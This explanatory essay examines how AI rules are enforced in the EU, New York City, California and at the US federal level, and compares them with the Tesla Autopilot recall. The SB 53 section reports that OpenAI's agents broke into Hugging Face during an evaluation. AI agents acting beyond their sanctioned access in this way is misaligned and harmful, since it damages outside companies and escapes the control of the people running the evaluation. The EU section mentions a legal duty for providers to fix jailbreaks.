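With the standards still unfinished, the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those for AI built into other products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models follow a different timetable and began to apply in August 2025.

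Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. This aim is reasonable, because a small firm that guessed wrongly about the law might have to rebuild its product, and a rule that nobody knows how to follow may produce only paperwork. But the hazards remain while the requirements are delayed. An applicant rejected by faulty software in early 2027 will lack protections that the original Act would have provided.

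Tying the start of a law to the completion of standards also creates a bad incentive, because companies that want to delay compliance can help write the standards. The official explanations for the delay are more ordinary and may well fully account for it. The new deadlines are also at risk, because if the standards now expected in April 2027 slipped by another 18 months, they would arrive in October 2028, after both deadlines.

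The EU acted much faster in another part of the same regulation, which bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That was just over four months after the regulation entered into force. The difference in speed is probably largely because the harm was easy to see, few people would defend the product, and lawmakers could describe the forbidden result without waiting for a technical standard.

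The ban is also unusually specific about fixes. It covers systems made to generate such images, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests measures such as refusal training and filters, which must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. If users get around the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. This comes close to a legal duty to fix jailbreaks, although the preamble sets no deadline and accepts partial fixes. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the model, so a developer that has released its weights may have to do less.

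The ban is too recent to have an enforcement record. The preamble sets one useful deadline for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. When national authorities ask the office to act against a system, it should tell them within four months whether it intends to, and give its reasons if it does not. Like the US Transportation Department's deadline for answering the NTSB, this one can be met without fixing the problem.

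### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has a longer record of enforcement. Software that scores job applicants can favour one sex or ethnic group over another, and the applicants may never know. In 2021 the city enacted Local Law 144, which covers AI in hiring. The law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July that year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it.

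An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects different groups. Suppose it passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The *impact ratio* for women is then

0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7

American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scored 0.7 would have to publish the figure but could keep using the software unless it broke another law. The city hoped that publishing the figures would let job seekers avoid biased employers, and that employers would then want fairer tools.

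*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how much public disclosure the law produced. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two firms could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so a missing report may mean that an employer uses no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is breaking it. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones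 that don't, a situation the study calls *null compliance*.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. They would have a financial reason to do so, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

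The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

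The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not catch employers that had ignored the law altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It relied mainly on complaints, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants seldom know how software judged them and most test calls were misdirected. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. If the department lacks the power, more staff would not help.

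The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will train staff, track complaints and examine published audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found. The accepted changes should help applicants who complain, but they do little about employers that draw no complaints.

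*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether New York's law reduces hiring discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor. The law created a market for auditors and made public some information that had been secret, but no one has measured a reduction in harm.

### California's reporting rule and the Hugging Face break-in

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers the most powerful AI models and aims mainly to collect information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to applying the law, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave society unprotected if they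 wait. California therefore lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. New York State and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

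The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during an evaluation. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model.

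A high reporting threshold has some merit, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important ones. But this attack involved about 700 agents and became one of the main pieces of evidence about the risks of AI agents. A law meant to give the state such evidence did not require OpenAI to supply it. Aviation handles the same problem by collecting reports of near misses separately, but California has no equivalent system for AI.

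Because OpenAI had no legal duty to open its records, it could also set terms for the outside investigation. It had detected irregular activity in May, but it let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess the safeguards involved or how well the company had investigated and repaired the problem. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. After an air crash, by contrast, the NTSB excludes the companies involved from its analysis.

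California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that may answer some of these questions. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a legal finding. Even if it is correct, a $1 million fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the legal order to comply would probably matter more.

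The public will learn little from the incident reports before 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries. Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the legislature's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

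State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Newsom's September 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It might have, but an audit would have prevented the attack only if the auditors had examined how OpenAI isolated its internal tests and the company had acted on their findings. At the time of the veto, eight members of Congress from California called the risks hypothetical. After the attack, two of them told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill, and one said federal regulation would be better.

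### Federal orders and voluntary promises

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, yet the federal government has acted faster than California or the EU. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

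The 19 days show that a government can take a leading AI model off the market almost immediately, but not that it used the right legal power. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and an executive order that same month expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's analysis, the combination amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

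Supporters can reply that a dangerous model might do its damage long before Congress passes a law. That is a good argument for emergency powers, but these usually come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of action "extraordinary" because it bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

Secrecy is a separate problem from the legal one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), whereas the FAA's order on the Otter was public. Some details could help attackers and should stay private, but other developers can't correct a flaw in their own models if they don't know what the government found. The return of Anthropic's models does not by itself show that anyone had fixed anything.

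The White House has been more open about the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

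Under the accord, companies would hire auditors within about three months, which is quick, and many proposals for overseeing AI companies begin with such audits. However, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A firm might pick an auditor suited to its existing practices, and the first audits may have little in common. The accord is also voluntary, like the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024. Companies could show that they had done, on average, about half of what they promised under those commitments. The accord's published deadlines at least make it easier to check. In February, outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and what that auditor is allowed to see.

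Britain and China have so far mostly announced plans, which have not yet produced a rule whose effect could be measured. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will pursue one when it leads the G20 in 2027. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should come after international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). China's economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

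### The recall of Tesla's Autopilot

Car regulators have a longer record of changing AI products that people already use. Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The suspected flaw was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

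In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. New software added more prominent warnings and extra checks when drivers switched on automatic steering. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to the feature. Tesla sent the update over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a dealer, which is the main obstacle in ordinary recalls.

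NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, reporting at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall remedy had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The next month, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter listing 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update.

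Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because with two million cars on the road, some would occur even after a very good repair. To measure the remedy's effect, investigators would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update. But NHTSA had good reason to doubt the remedy, because an attention check that a driver can turn off is weak protection against inattentive drivers.

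The case shows that a high adoption rate does not guarantee an effective fix. The recall came 28 months after the investigation began, and a few months later the regulator doubted the result. Still, NHTSA followed up better than the other regulators. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which driver-assistance software was in use shortly before impact. It can also test cars itself and order a recall if a manufacturer refuses. New York's hiring regulator had no comparable reports and, in practice, no means to examine the software.

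### Where the process most often fails

The cases can be compared by when each measure was supposed to begin, what the authorities did with it, and whether anyone measured the result.

| Measure | Adopted | Start | Enforcement so far | Measured change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None, as the duties have not begun | None possible yet |
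| EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| New York City's hiring law | 2021 | Enforced from July 2023 | Rare | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | State investigation of the OpenAI attack | Unknown |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | At once | Anthropic withdrew both models for 19 days | None published |
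| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | Too early to judge |
| Tesla Autopilot recall | December 2023 | Software sent over the internet | Tesla changed the product | Uncertain; NHTSA opened a second investigation |

Checking whether a measure worked is the step most often missing, and only NHTSA is known to have done it. This is partly because several of the measures are less than a year old, and it is too soon to expect results from them. That doesn't explain the lack of a check on New York's law, which is more than three years old.

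Governments wrote a rule or reached an agreement in every case, so this seems to be the easiest step, but the wording caused problems later. New York let employers decide whether its law applied to them, and California's definition left out attacks during evaluations. A more energetic regulator would have run into the same limits, although both cases could also count as failures of enforcement. Late starts were mainly a European problem, because Europe made its law depend on standards that did not exist.

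These seven prominent cases are too few to estimate how often AI regulation fails, and they would not include cases where a regulator quietly persuaded a company to fix a model.

Lawmakers could make it much easier to tell whether a rule worked by deciding how to measure success before it takes effect. New York could have required every large employer to register its hiring software, including software the employer considered outside the law, and to record selection rates from the year before the audits began. Researchers could then have compared employers with and without audits. Because employers had kept no such records, even a well-funded regulator could not reconstruct the baseline once the law was in force.
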